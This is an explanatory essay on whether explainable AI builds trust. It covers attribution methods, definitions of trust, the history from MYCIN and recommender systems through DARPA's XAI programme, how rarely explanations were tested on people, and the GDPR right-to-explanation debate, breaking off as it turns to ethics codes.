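# Explainable AI as the Answer to Distrust: How the Belief Arose and Why It Is Criticised

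## What explainable AI is and what it means to trust a machine

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research and tools that aim to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. The field exists because many of the most accurate systems learn their rules from data and store them in a form that nobody can read. A bank, hospital or court may enter hundreds of facts about a person into such a system and get back a number that often even the engineers cannot explain. People call such a system a black box. Work on the problem is older than the name, which became common after DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched a programme under that name in 2016.

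Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026) write in *Beware of “Explanations” of AI* that hopes for more trust, wider adoption and compliance with regulation have driven the growth of explainable AI. Whether the hope for more trust is realistic depends on what “explanation” and “trust” mean, and both words have several meanings.

### Two ways to explain a refused loan

Suppose a bank turns down a woman's loan application. In the first version of this example, the bank uses a scorecard. An applicant gets three points for an income above £30,000, four for debts below a third of income, and three for five years without a missed payment. An applicant needs at least six points to get the loan. She earns £24,000, owes £15,000 and has never missed a payment, so she scores three. Anyone with the scorecard can redo the sum and see that if she brought her debts below £8,000, she would have seven points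 and get the loan.

The scorecard is an interpretable model, one designed to be simple enough for a person to follow how it actually reaches its result. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, give decision trees, rule-based models and linear formulas as the usual examples. They warn that a decision tree with a thousand branching points is arguably no easier to follow than the models people call opaque.

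In the second version, the bank has replaced the scorecard with a model that combines several thousand decision trees. The model gives the same woman a score of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the bank refuses her. Every step is ordinary arithmetic that the engineers could print, but no one could tell from the printout why she failed. Secrecy can have the same effect as complexity. If the bank hid its three-line scorecard, the applicant would not know why she failed either. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) treats opacity as relative to a person, so a model can be clear to its developers and opaque to a doctor or a customer.

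To give the woman a reason, the bank now needs a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards. This account may not match what the model did, a problem the scorecard did not have. Researchers call the degree of match faithfulness. A post-hoc explanation can be local, covering one decision such as hers, or global, covering the model's behaviour in general.

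### How the main methods work

The most common post-hoc explanations are feature attributions, which give each input (a "feature", such as income) a share of the credit or blame for an output. Two methods dominate. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, in 2016. It starts from the applicant's file and generates many altered copies, some with a little more income, some with a little less debt. It runs the black box on every copy and records the scores. Then it fits a simple linear formula to those scores, giving most weight to the copies closest to the real file. If *f* is the black box, *g* the simple formula, *z* an altered copy and π(*z*) its closeness to the original, LIME looks for the *g* that makes

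Σ π(*z*) · [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]²

as small as possible, with a penalty for using many inputs. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation. They hold only in the neighbourhood of this applicant, and a richer one would get a different formula.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, uses a rule from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among its members when each member's contribution depends on who else is playing. SHAP treats the inputs as the team and the score as the winnings.

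The calculation is short if the bank's model has just two inputs, income and debt. Say the approval score is 0.50 with neither input known, 0.40 with only income known, 0.30 with only debt known, and 0.10 with both known. Income's share of the drop from 0.50 to 0.10 depends on which input comes first, so the method calculates that share for both orders and averages the results.

| Order in which the inputs become known | Change due to income | Change due to debt |
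|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 | 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30 |
| Debt, then income | 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20 | 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | −0.15 | −0.25 |

The two values sum to −0.40, the whole drop. Shapley values always add up this way, which is a large part of the method's appeal. Low income alone lowers the model's output by 0.10, and high debt alone lowers it by 0.20. The remaining 0.10 of the drop appears only when both are present, and Shapley averaging splits it evenly, 0.05 to each. That split is a convention about fairness and doesn't correspond to anything inside the model.

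With *n* inputs there are *n*! orders, or more than two billion billion for twenty inputs, so practical versions of SHAP rely on sampling or on shortcuts that suit particular kinds of model. To represent an input that is "not known", they usually average the model's scores over values from a reference group of other applicants, and a different reference group can produce different attributions for the same person.

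An attribution describes the model. Afroogh and colleagues give the example of a loan decision in which LIME marks "age" as important. A reader learns nothing from this about whether age affects a person's creditworthiness, because age might be a proxy for something else, or the model might be repeating an old bias in its data.

For images, the counterpart is a saliency map, which colours each part of a picture according to how strongly the output depends on it. On a mammogram, the bright area might fall on a lump. The map shows which pixels influenced the output, but the viewer has to work out what about them mattered.

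A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the output to change, such as "Had you owed £7,000 instead of £15,000, the bank would have approved the loan." A program can find such a statement by trying altered versions of the applicant's file until one close to the original results in approval, without anyone looking inside the model. Ferrario and Loi note that counterfactuals can also serve as advice on how to get a better result. But a decision usually has several counterfactuals, and some are useless to the applicant, such as one that requires her to be ten years younger, so somebody has to choose which to show her.

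Users can ask a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to explain its answer, and it will reply in fluent prose. Early XAI researchers did not have to deal with this kind of explanation. The explanation is another output of the model, and its fluency is not evidence that it faithfully describes how the model produced the answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead try to work out how a network's internal parts combine to produce its outputs, and their findings are mostly for specialists.

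### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is an attitude a person holds. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, trace much of the field's thinking to a 1995 model of trust within organisations by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. In that model, trusting someone means being willing to make yourself vulnerable to their actions because you expect them to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can check on them. Trust therefore requires having something at stake. A loan officer who loses nothing when a loan goes bad may follow an AI system's scores without trusting them.

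Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the system. In *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) call a system trustworthy to a person in a given context if it works properly there and the person would be justified in believing so. They deliberately leave "works properly" vague, since a hiring system that met its written specification but treated candidates unfairly would not qualify. People may trust a system that is not trustworthy, as when a judge puts great trust in a racist risk-scoring system, or refuse to trust one that is, as when an elderly driver distrusts a very reliable navigation system.

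Under the second condition, a scoring model could predict defaults very well and still not be trustworthy to an officer who has no good grounds for believing that it does. Kästner and colleagues argue that an accurate explanation is one way to supply those grounds. Ferrario and Loi start from a simpler definition, taken from work on medical AI by Durán and Jongsma, which at least provisionally equates trustworthiness with reliability, meaning that the system gives correct results most of the time. On that definition, a good test record might be all the officer needs. A fair amount of the disagreement about explanations reflects this choice of definition.

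Reliance is a kind of behaviour, which Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, define as a human decision or action that takes the AI's recommendation into account. It often follows trust, but not always. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, note that people may have to use a technology at work even though they distrust the company behind it. Visser and colleagues cite an older finding by Lee and Moray that operators left automation unused when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. Two loan officers with the same opinion of a model could therefore treat its scores differently if one has thirty years' experience. A questionnaire about trust and a count of how often people follow the AI's advice measure different things, so a study that reports only one has not established the other.

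Some philosophers define trust as a kind of reliance. In the account that Ferrario and Loi adopt, trust is reliance with little or no monitoring. An officer who accepts every score but rechecks every file would rely on the model while hardly trusting it.

It also matters who is doing the trusting. The applicant does not use the model herself, but she has to decide whether to trust the bank that runs it. Duenser and Douglas argue that trust in AI generally includes trust in the people responsible for the system. An explanation that satisfies the loan officer may therefore not help the applicant decide.

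Because people can trust a system too much, careful writers speak of appropriate (or calibrated) trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the system is. Suppose a model's recommendation is right in 90 files out of 100. An officer who accepts all 100 follows ten wrong recommendations, which is over-reliance. An officer who ignores the model gives up whatever help the other 90 could have offered, which the literature calls disuse. Peters and Visser observe that raising people's trust in all cases corrects only disuse. To avoid over-reliance, the officer needs reasons *not* to rely on the model in particular cases, so an explanation has to help her tell the ten wrong recommendations from the 90 right ones.

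People can trust a system the right amount by accident. An officer might trust a good model because its screen looks professional, and would have trusted a bad one just as much. Jacovi and colleagues, whose account Ferrario and Loi discuss, therefore reserve the term "warranted trust" for trust that is caused by the system's trustworthiness. An experimenter can test for it by making the system better or worse and seeing whether people's trust changes accordingly.

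### Helpful, necessary or sufficient

In 2021 Kästner and colleagues named the assumption that connects all this to explainable AI. Their explainability-trust hypothesis reads: "Explainability is a suitable means for facilitating trust in a stakeholder." They found it stated or implied across a large body of work, but did not endorse it. They illustrated it with a dozen quotations from other researchers, followed by five that were more cautious, either referring to appropriate trust or using words like "could". These quotations don't measure how common the belief is, but Duenser and Douglas offer a rough count. Of 172 papers on responsible AI that discussed trust in some detail, 108 discussed it in connection with transparency and explainability. The next most frequent themes, accountability and reliability, had 23 each. Many of the 108 assumed that explanations build trust.

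As worded, the hypothesis claims only that explanations help, not how often. Kästner and colleagues give three reasons why an explanation might fail to raise trust: the person may already trust the system completely, the explanation may expose a fault, or the person may be unable to understand it or use it to judge the system. Exposing a fault would be a failure for a bank that wanted its officers to accept more scores, but a success for anyone who wanted the officers' trust to be appropriate. So "explanations help trust" can mean that explanations raise trust or that they make it more appropriate, and the same experiment can support one claim and undermine the other.

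A much stronger claim is that explanations are necessary, so that without them people will not, or should not, trust an AI system. One of the quotations that Kästner and colleagues collected is "In order for humans to trust black-box methods, we need explainability". Several others say only that explainability will enhance trust. One clear case of well-founded trust in an unexplained system would refute the claim that explanations are necessary, but not this weaker claim. Even a hundred experiments showing that explanations raise trust would not establish that they are necessary.

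Writers on both sides switch between the two. Afroogh and colleagues, who want to replace XAI with expert verification of systems' outputs, reject the assumption that explanations of a model's inner workings are "always necessary or beneficial for trust", but grant that explanations sometimes foster it. Ferrario and Loi point out that Durán and Jongsma write in one place that more transparency is not always necessary, and in another that it is "necessary, although not sufficient". Whether explainability is necessary may also depend on the kind of trust. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, accepts that it is plausibly necessary for some kinds, but argues that those are the wrong kinds to have towards AI.

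Critics who call the belief in explanations a dogma are objecting to the claim that explanations are necessary for trust. People repeat this claim as obvious and seldom check it. Someone can reject it and still think that explanations are often useful.

The critics' other word, "panacea", fits the claim that explanations are sufficient, meaning that a system earns trust simply by explaining itself. Few researchers would defend this claim explicitly. Afroogh and colleagues worry that organisations act on it anyway when they treat a black box as safe because it comes with an explanation, even though no qualified person has checked the results. One can reject this claim and keep the rest of the belief. *Explainable AI* (2024), a study of what makes a good explanation in health care, calls for both explanations and outside validation of the system's accuracy. The claim also fails logically. The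 bank could give the loan applicant a perfectly faithful account of a model that marks people down for their postcode, and she would then have a good reason to distrust it.

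## How researchers came to tie explanation to trust

The idea that people will trust a computer's advice if it comes with reasons goes back at least to the expert systems of the 1970s. An expert system reaches conclusions by applying if-then rules that programmers collected from human specialists. One of the best known was MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan and others developed at Stanford to identify the bacteria causing an infection and recommend antibiotics.

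### A debugging command that doctors could read

MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in Buchanan and Shortliffe's 1984 book about the project, describes how Shortliffe added a command, RULE, that displayed in LISP code the rule the program was working on. At its weekly meetings, the group realised that the same rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a doctor. In 1973 Gorry, reviewing an MIT group's work on kidney failure, argued that a program had to explain its reasons if experts were to use it and correct it. The MYCIN group at Stanford extended the argument from the experts who build a system to the doctors who would consult it. They recalled that the need for explanation to encourage acceptance by physicians "seemed immediately intuitive".

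Two commands, WHY and HOW, soon replaced RULE. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a session in which the doctor types WHY when asked whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. MYCIN lists what it has already established: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. It then prints the rule it is trying to apply. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8 on the program's scale of certainty) that the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY moves one step up the chain and gives the reason the program needs to identify the family. HOW works in the other direction. When the doctor uses it to ask how MYCIN established that the organism is gram-negative, the program replies that the doctor said so in answer to question 11.

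MYCIN printed the rules it was actually using, so its explanations were sure to be faithful, an advantage most later explanations lack. Users still found many of the answers unsatisfactory. A rule connected a finding to a conclusion without giving the medical reason for the connection, which was a serious gap for anyone trying to learn from the program. The developers also found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user already knew.

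Researchers linked explanation to acceptance before they had evidence for the link. Scott and colleagues opened the original version of *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* (1977) by asserting that experts and non-experts are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. By 1984 the group had five reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. They reasoned that users who followed the program through several test cases and found its steps reasonable would be more likely to trust its conclusions on new cases.

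For *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981), Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible requirements for a computer consultant on a scale from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its decisions rated highest, with an average of 1.42, while never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45. The 1984 chapter cites the survey as confirming the group's early intuition, but the evidence is weaker than that. Of the 146 physicians, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing, and 46% of the 146 had no experience with computers. Most were rating a kind of machine they had never used. Their answers make sense, since a doctor who expects a program to make some mistakes has a use for explanations that might expose them. But the survey did not test whether explanations make doctors trust a program more, let alone whether they trust it at the right times. MYCIN never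 went into clinical use, so it could not provide that evidence either.

### Recommender systems and the goal of acceptance

By 2000 some researchers had turned to a more commercial problem, explaining recommender systems. These systems suggest films, books or products, often by collaborative filtering, which predicts what a customer will like from the ratings of people with similar tastes. Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl described them in 2000 as black boxes and tested different ways of explaining their suggestions. The most compelling was a bar chart of how people with similar tastes had rated the film. They reported experimental evidence that explanations can improve acceptance of the system.

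Bilgic and Mooney wrote in 2005 that users benefit from a system's recommendations only if they trust and accept them. Yet their own results suggested that acceptance was a poor goal. According to Gedikli and colleagues' summary, explanations based on similar users' ratings promoted items well but made it harder for users to judge an item's true quality. A chart full of high ratings makes a film attractive to nearly everyone, including people who will dislike it. Bilgic and Mooney proposed using keywords from the item's description instead, to help users estimate how much they would like it.

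By 2005 recommender researchers had evidence that an explanation could raise acceptance while making people's judgement worse, but raising trust remained a goal. In 2006 Pu and Chen described their field as the design of "trust-inducing interfaces", a phrase that leaves open whether the system deserves the trust.

### When the builders no longer understood their models

The people who built MYCIN and the early recommenders knew how these systems worked, and the explanations were mostly for outsiders. That changed in 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network that recognises images, won a major competition, with the correct label missing from its five best guesses for only 15.3% of the pictures. Soon afterwards Zeiler and Fergus, who were trying to see what such networks had learned, wrote that there was "no clear understanding of why they perform so well". The worry was older than that. *Flexible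 and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1993 paper in which Gerald Peterson argued that people would not use neural networks in critical applications unless they were convinced the networks were reliable, and that this required an understanding of their "inner workings". After 2012 neural networks became useful enough for the problem to matter to many more people.

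Researchers responded with tools for their own use, such as pictures of what individual layers of a network detect. LIME, a 2016 method that fits a simple formula around a single prediction, dates from the same period. Its inventors did run an experiment with users and noted that explanations could show when *not* to trust a prediction. But they described the general benefit as "getting humans to trust and use machine learning effectively". Visser and colleagues object that this wording focuses on explanations that confirm correct predictions and neglects those that expose wrong ones.

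Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020) use this history in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* to argue against measuring explanations by trust. On their account, the developers of older systems believed that their programs worked and used explanations to win acceptance from a sceptical public, including corporate buyers. As the field changed, pairing explanation with trust became "a habit more than best-practice". They found that people who advocate trust as a measure tend to be those who want their models adopted.

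Davis and colleagues object partly because they think trust should come from using a system that proves reliable and useful. A designer who adjusts the explanation until users report more trust may skip that process and mislead them about what the system can do. Davis and colleagues call this a form of "metric hacking". They would stop measuring trust in short experiments altogether and instead measure whether the explanation helps people do something, such as find the cause of a model's error. One group does the task with the model's output alone and another with the output plus the explanation. If the second group does no better, the claim that the explanation is useful fails. In a study they cite, people identified trees from a picture of a single leaf. Those who saw only the model's answer did about as well as the model working alone, which suggests that they were copying it. Those who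 also saw an explanation did better than both the model and the people who saw only its answer.

The history in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* fits recommender systems well but MYCIN less neatly. Davis and colleagues write that researchers first developed explanations of older systems to increase users' trust, but Shortliffe wrote his first explanation command to find faults in his own program. Explanation is therefore at least as old as a tool for developers as it is as a way to win over users. The Stanford group's account does support the word "habit", since the group assumed on intuition that explanations would win physicians' acceptance and surveyed them only years later. In 2016, largely because of DARPA, tools that researchers had made to understand their own networks gained the new purpose of helping people outside the laboratory trust AI appropriately.

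### The DARPA programme

DARPA published its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, on 10 August 2016. Its central claim was that explainable AI would be "essential if users are to understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the coming generation of AI systems. DARPA had in mind intelligence analysts, who need to know why an algorithm has flagged some activity before deciding whether to pursue it, and operators of autonomous vehicles, who need to know how a vehicle makes decisions before sending it on another mission.

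DARPA's word "appropriately" made its goal better than the acceptance that recommender researchers had pursued, because a user who learned to distrust a bad system would count as a success. DARPA also called explanations "essential", but it stated this as a premise and cited no experiment to support it.

DARPA also assumed an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, illustrate it with a chart that became one of the best-known images in the field. The chart plots learning performance against explainability, with deep learning at the accurate but opaque end, decision trees at the explainable but less accurate end, and other methods in between. Gunning and Aha call the chart "notional", meaning that the positions sketch the general idea and do not come from measurements. A reader could easily miss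 that word and mistake the chart for a finding.

DARPA outlined three ways for the programme to give developers better options along this trade-off. Teams could alter deep learning so that it learned features people could understand, develop more accurate interpretable models, or explain a black box from outside, as LIME does. Work began in May 2017 with eleven technical teams, each building a model and an interface to explain it. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, worked on the psychology of explanation. DARPA had also hoped that this team would produce a computational model of how people respond to explanations, but that proved too ambitious, and the team delivered descriptive models instead.

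One of these set out how an explanation was supposed to lead to trust. The user receives a recommendation with an explanation, which changes the user's mental model, or picture of how the system works. A more accurate mental model should improve the user's performance on the task, and all of this contributes to appropriate or inappropriate trust. An experimenter can measure each step separately, which can help locate a failure. For example, an explanation might satisfy users without correcting their picture of the system. The evaluators at the Naval Research Laboratory planned to compare systems that gave full, partial or no explanations, along with a standard system that could not explain itself.

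The research teams ended up running user studies with about 12,700 participants. Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 set of slides by the programme's second manager, breaks the figure down: researchers guided about 1,900 people through an experiment in person or by video, and the other 10,800 worked through one unsupervised, for instance on Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. His main findings were mixed:

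- Users preferred AI systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave only decisions.
- Explanations improved people's performance only when the task was difficult enough for the explanation to help.
- Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and were particularly valuable in unusual cases.
- The mental effort of interpreting an explanation could make people perform worse.
- Measurements could change over time.
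- Letting users advise the system raised their trust significantly more than explanations alone.

The last result came from a Berkeley team working on self-driving cars. Users could give the car written rules containing real-world knowledge that its training had missed, and the car would change its behaviour. Turek reports that this improved both safety and trust. His summary does not separate how much trust came from the car being safer and how much came from users having more say over it.

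The finding about wrong answers is the most encouraging for DARPA's original goal, since people need help most when the AI is mistaken. But Turek lists no finding on whether explanations made trust more appropriate across the programme, or on whether users could trust a system appropriately without them. A preference for explained decisions shows only that people like explanations. Another result on the slides suggests that understanding a system doesn't guarantee doing the job well. Radiologists who saw examples chosen to explain how an algorithm detected a collapsed lung could predict the algorithm's answer better than whether the patient had the condition.

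The assumed tension between explanation and accuracy also turned out to be weaker than the chart implied. A method called guided zoom used a technique from explanation research to check whether a network was using the right evidence in an image. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on a set of bird pictures, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. These are small gains on one kind of task, but they show that work on explanation need not reduce accuracy.

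### How seldom researchers asked people

DARPA required its teams to test their explanations on people, which was unusual. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed papers from twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020, and found 312 that introduced a method for explaining a machine learning model. A third of these offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable. Only 22% included a user study, and fewer than a quarter of those studies involved experts in the relevant field. So about one paper in twenty tested its method on people like the doctors or analysts who might use it.

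Evaluation became more rigorous over the period in one respect, as more papers used automatic measurements, such as deleting the inputs an explanation marks as important and checking whether the model's output changes. The share of papers with user studies stayed at around 20%.

A much larger count found a much lower rate of testing with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a professional librarian to search a database of published papers and preprints. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 mentioned human evaluation in the title or abstract, and when the team read these, they found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation on people.

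The 0.7% is almost certainly too low. Suh and colleagues read only papers whose title or abstract contained a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback", and their list left out "user study", probably the most common term. They would also have missed papers that described an experiment only in the main text. They reply that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7%, but if the 22% that Nauta and colleagues found held for the whole literature, the error would be about thirtyfold. The two counts differ in scope, because Nauta and colleagues looked only at papers from leading conferences that presented a new method. For papers of that kind, one in five is the better estimate, because the reviewers classified the papers themselves instead of relying on the wording of abstracts. Neither count suggests that testing on people was normal.

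Some of the tests were also weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part. Suh and colleagues complain that many evaluations only asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, or had them choose between it and an obviously worse alternative. Only some user studies measure trust, so even fewer papers must have tested the explainability-trust hypothesis.

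Nauta and colleagues collect several good reasons to leave people out of tests of explanations, including the cost of experiments and users' tendency to favour simple explanations that match what they already expect. People also usually can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, so asking them is a poor way to find out. These reasons justify testing faithfulness automatically, but they don't justify leaving people out when a researcher claims that an explanation will make people trust a system.

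### What kept the belief going

Researchers still start from the same assumption. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) finds the idea "that we trust what we understand" throughout earlier work on explanation, and suggests that people may also need trust because explaining is difficult. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) reports an experiment with software agents that act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, including a pancake robot. One hypothesis was that people would trust an agent more if it explained itself, either in full or by contrasting what it did with what it might have done. Neither kind of explanation made a significant difference to trust compared with no explanation. One null result doesn't show that there is no effect, but researchers still expected one five years after Kästner and colleagues had warned against assuming it.

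The evidence for why the belief lasted is circumstantial, but funding probably played a part. DARPA had made appropriate trust the aim of a four-year programme, and researchers picked up the language. One of the cautious statements about trust that Kästner and colleagues collected repeats DARPA's goal almost word for word, including the phrase "generation of artificially intelligent partners". Researchers who introduce a paper with a funder's goal have not necessarily examined the evidence for it, and readers who see the same sentence in dozens of introductions may take it for an established result.

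Researchers also had more to gain from inventing explanation methods than from testing them. DARPA asked for new or modified machine learning techniques and excluded work that would mainly bring gradual improvements. It did require user studies, but it funded eleven teams to build systems and only one to study the psychology of explanation. Of the conference papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed, 312 introduced a new method and 49 only applied or evaluated existing ones, although papers of the second kind became much more common in 2019 and 2020. A new method can get into a leading conference with a few convincing pictures and some automatic measurements. An experiment with doctors takes longer, costs more and may show that the method doesn't help. As early as 2017, Tim Miller and two colleagues criticised researchers in the field for relying on their own intuitions. Of the 253 papers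 that Suh and colleagues selected, 11 cited that criticism, and 5 of those 11 included no human evaluation.

Loose use of the word "trust" also led researchers to tie explanation to trust. The Stanford group wanted doctors to accept MYCIN, recommender researchers wanted customers to accept suggestions, and DARPA wanted soldiers and analysts to trust AI only when it deserved it. All of them could call their aim trust, so a result about one aim could pass as support for another. Kästner and colleagues distinguish two motives behind the word. A company may want more people to use its product whether or not it is any good, while society has an interest in people trusting reliable systems. A bar chart that makes every film look appealing helps the company at society's expense, yet a researcher could report it as an explanation that increases trust.

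## How explanation became a demand in law, ethics codes and industry

On 27 April 2016, a few months before DARPA published its call for proposals, the European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It governs what organisations may do with information about identifiable people, and it has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal effects on them or affect them about as seriously. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, the person explicitly consents, or another law authorises it.

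Articles 13 to 15 require the organisation to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions and to tell the person what consequences to expect. Articles 13 and 14 apply when the organisation obtains the data, and Article 15 applies when the person asks. EU legislators did not define "meaningful". If a bank's model refuses a loan with no loan officer involved, the phrase might entitle the applicant to a paragraph on how the bank scores people in general, or to an explanation of why she scored 0.10. The stated purpose of Articles 13 and 14 is "fair and transparent processing", and neither mentions trust.

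### The dispute over a right to explanation

Goodman and Flaxman (2016) did much to make the phrase "right to explanation" famous with a short workshop paper for machine learning researchers, *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*. They predicted that the GDPR "will also effectively create" such a right. In their view, an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, so that a reader could tell which inputs matter most and whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan for a member of a minority. They pointed out that a company breaking the rules could be fined €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater, and they presented the law as an opportunity for computer scientists.

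Part of Goodman and Flaxman's case concerned discrimination. They simulated a lender whose applicants all had a 95% chance of repaying, whatever their race. The lender approved a loan only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval for the applicant's chance of repaying was above 90%. In samples of 500 people, non-white applicants got no loans when they made up less than 30% of the population, because the lender had too little data on them to be confident. Goodman and Flaxman took the complexity of such cases as a reason to want explanations that people can understand. But their example arguably supports a simple comparison of approval rates instead, which would expose the problem. A feature attribution for the model's prediction would give race almost no weight, because the model predicts about the same chance of repayment for everyone.

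Goodman and Flaxman's brief legal argument changed between versions. The first relied on Recital 71, a paragraph in the GDPR's preamble that lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have. A later version relied on Articles 13 and 14 instead. In another revision, they softened "will" to "may".

The best-known reply was *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining a specific decision, and explanations given before a decision from those given after it. They thought the public debate was about a right to have a specific decision explained afterwards, and they could not find that right in any binding part of the GDPR.

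Recital 71 of the GDPR describes a right to an explanation, but EU courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles, not as a source of rights. Article 22 lists human intervention, a chance to express one's view and a chance to contest the decision, but no explanation. The drafting history suggests that this omission was deliberate. In 2013 the European Parliament proposed putting the right to an explanation in a binding article. In 2014 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed putting it in a recital instead, and the final law followed the Council's proposal.

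Wachter and colleagues argued that Articles 13 and 14 did not create a right to an explanation of a specific decision. A bank has to provide the information when it collects the data, before any decision exists, so it can describe only the system. Article 15 was a better candidate, since a person can use it at any time. But after reviewing how courts and governments had applied a similar provision in a 1995 directive, the researchers concluded that Article 15 also covered only the system's general workings. They called this more limited right a "right to be informed".

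Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017), criticised both papers. They argued that Goodman and Flaxman had barely defended their claim, and that Wachter and colleagues had disproved only a narrow version of it under a sweeping title. Selbst and Powles predicted that the first company to be sued would cite that title in its defence. In their view, Articles 13 to 15 do create a right to explanation, whatever one calls it, because information about a system's logic has to be meaningful to the person receiving it, who probably has no technical training. As a practical test, they proposed that the information should at least let the person use her other rights, for instance by helping her judge whether she has a discrimination claim.

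Selbst and Powles also attacked the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. A trained model generally gives the same output for the same input, so anyone with a complete account of the bank's model could enter the applicant's details and find out why she scored 0.10. But a complete account of several thousand decision trees would be useless to her. A short one, such as a list of the inputs that matter most on average, could describe how the bank scores people without telling her what went wrong with her own application. The distinction therefore matters for any explanation that a customer could read. Selbst and Powles's better argument is the practical test, which a list of averages might well fail.

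The two sides disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Wachter and colleagues accepted that the GDPR entitles people to some explanation of how a system works, and Selbst and Powles did not claim that it requires a complete one. Both recognised that the rules might apply to few decisions. Wachter and colleagues worried that a decision could stop counting as "solely" automated if an employee just glanced at the output. Selbst and Powles replied that Europe's data protection authorities had already said in draft guidelines that token human involvement would not exempt a decision from the rules.

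In April 2018, a month before the GDPR took effect, Moerel and Storm (2018) reported in *Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* that scholars were still divided over whether it gave people a right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice settled the main point only in 2025, when it read Article 15 as granting that right.

The French Digital Republic Act, also from 2016, is more specific than the GDPR. Public bodies that use an algorithm to make a decision about a citizen must tell that citizen, on request, how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used and where they came from, what operations it carried out, and how it weighted the factors in the citizen's case. The Act also applies when an official makes the final decision with an algorithm's help, a case the GDPR's wording seems to leave out.

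### Whether the right was worth having

Edwards and Veale, in *Slave to the Algorithm* (2017), focused less on whether the right to an explanation existed than on whether it would help people. They reviewed several algorithmic scandals reported in the press and found that the GDPR would often have done little for the people affected. Many of the decisions that worry people are not fully automated. Companies can try to withhold details as trade secrets, and people may not know that an algorithm has made a decision about them. Data protection law also gives rights to individuals, while the harm often comes from how a system treats a group. For example, an explanation of why a bank refused one woman's application would not show her how it treats other women.

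Edwards and Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy", and in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) they called the danger "an illusion of remedy". People might get information they could not use, while legislators and researchers put their effort into providing it. They saw more promise in other parts of the GDPR, such as the right to have data erased and the duty to assess a risky system's impact in advance. They also wanted regulators and campaign groups to be able to check a whole system for accuracy and bias.

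They thought explanations could, among other things, help users better understand how machine learning models work, and so trust the systems and use them more effectively. But they objected to treating a right to explanation as a sufficient remedy for harm.

Wachter and Mittelstadt, two of the scholars who had denied that the legal right existed, then worked with Chris Russell on a way to give explanations without it. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), they recommended counterfactuals, which a company can give without revealing how its model works. They also wrote that building trust is "essential to increase societal acceptance of algorithmic decision-making".

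This aim resembles the MYCIN group's hope that explanations would make doctors accept their program, and it differs from helping people contest decisions. If an applicant learns that the bank refused her because of an error in her file, she has good grounds to appeal, but the explanation doesn't give her a good reason to trust the bank more.

### Ethics codes and the link to trust

Companies, governments and research institutes published dozens of ethics codes for AI in the second half of the 2010s, and these tied explanation to trust more closely than the GDPR had. Luciano Floridi, a co-author of the paper denying a legal right to explanation, led one of the most influential efforts, the 2018 framework *AI4People*. It combined existing lists of principles, including the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 and the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI. *Seen but overlooked*, a 2026 paper on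 animals in AI ethics, recounts that Floridi and colleagues found 47 principles, which overlapped so much that they could be reduced to five.

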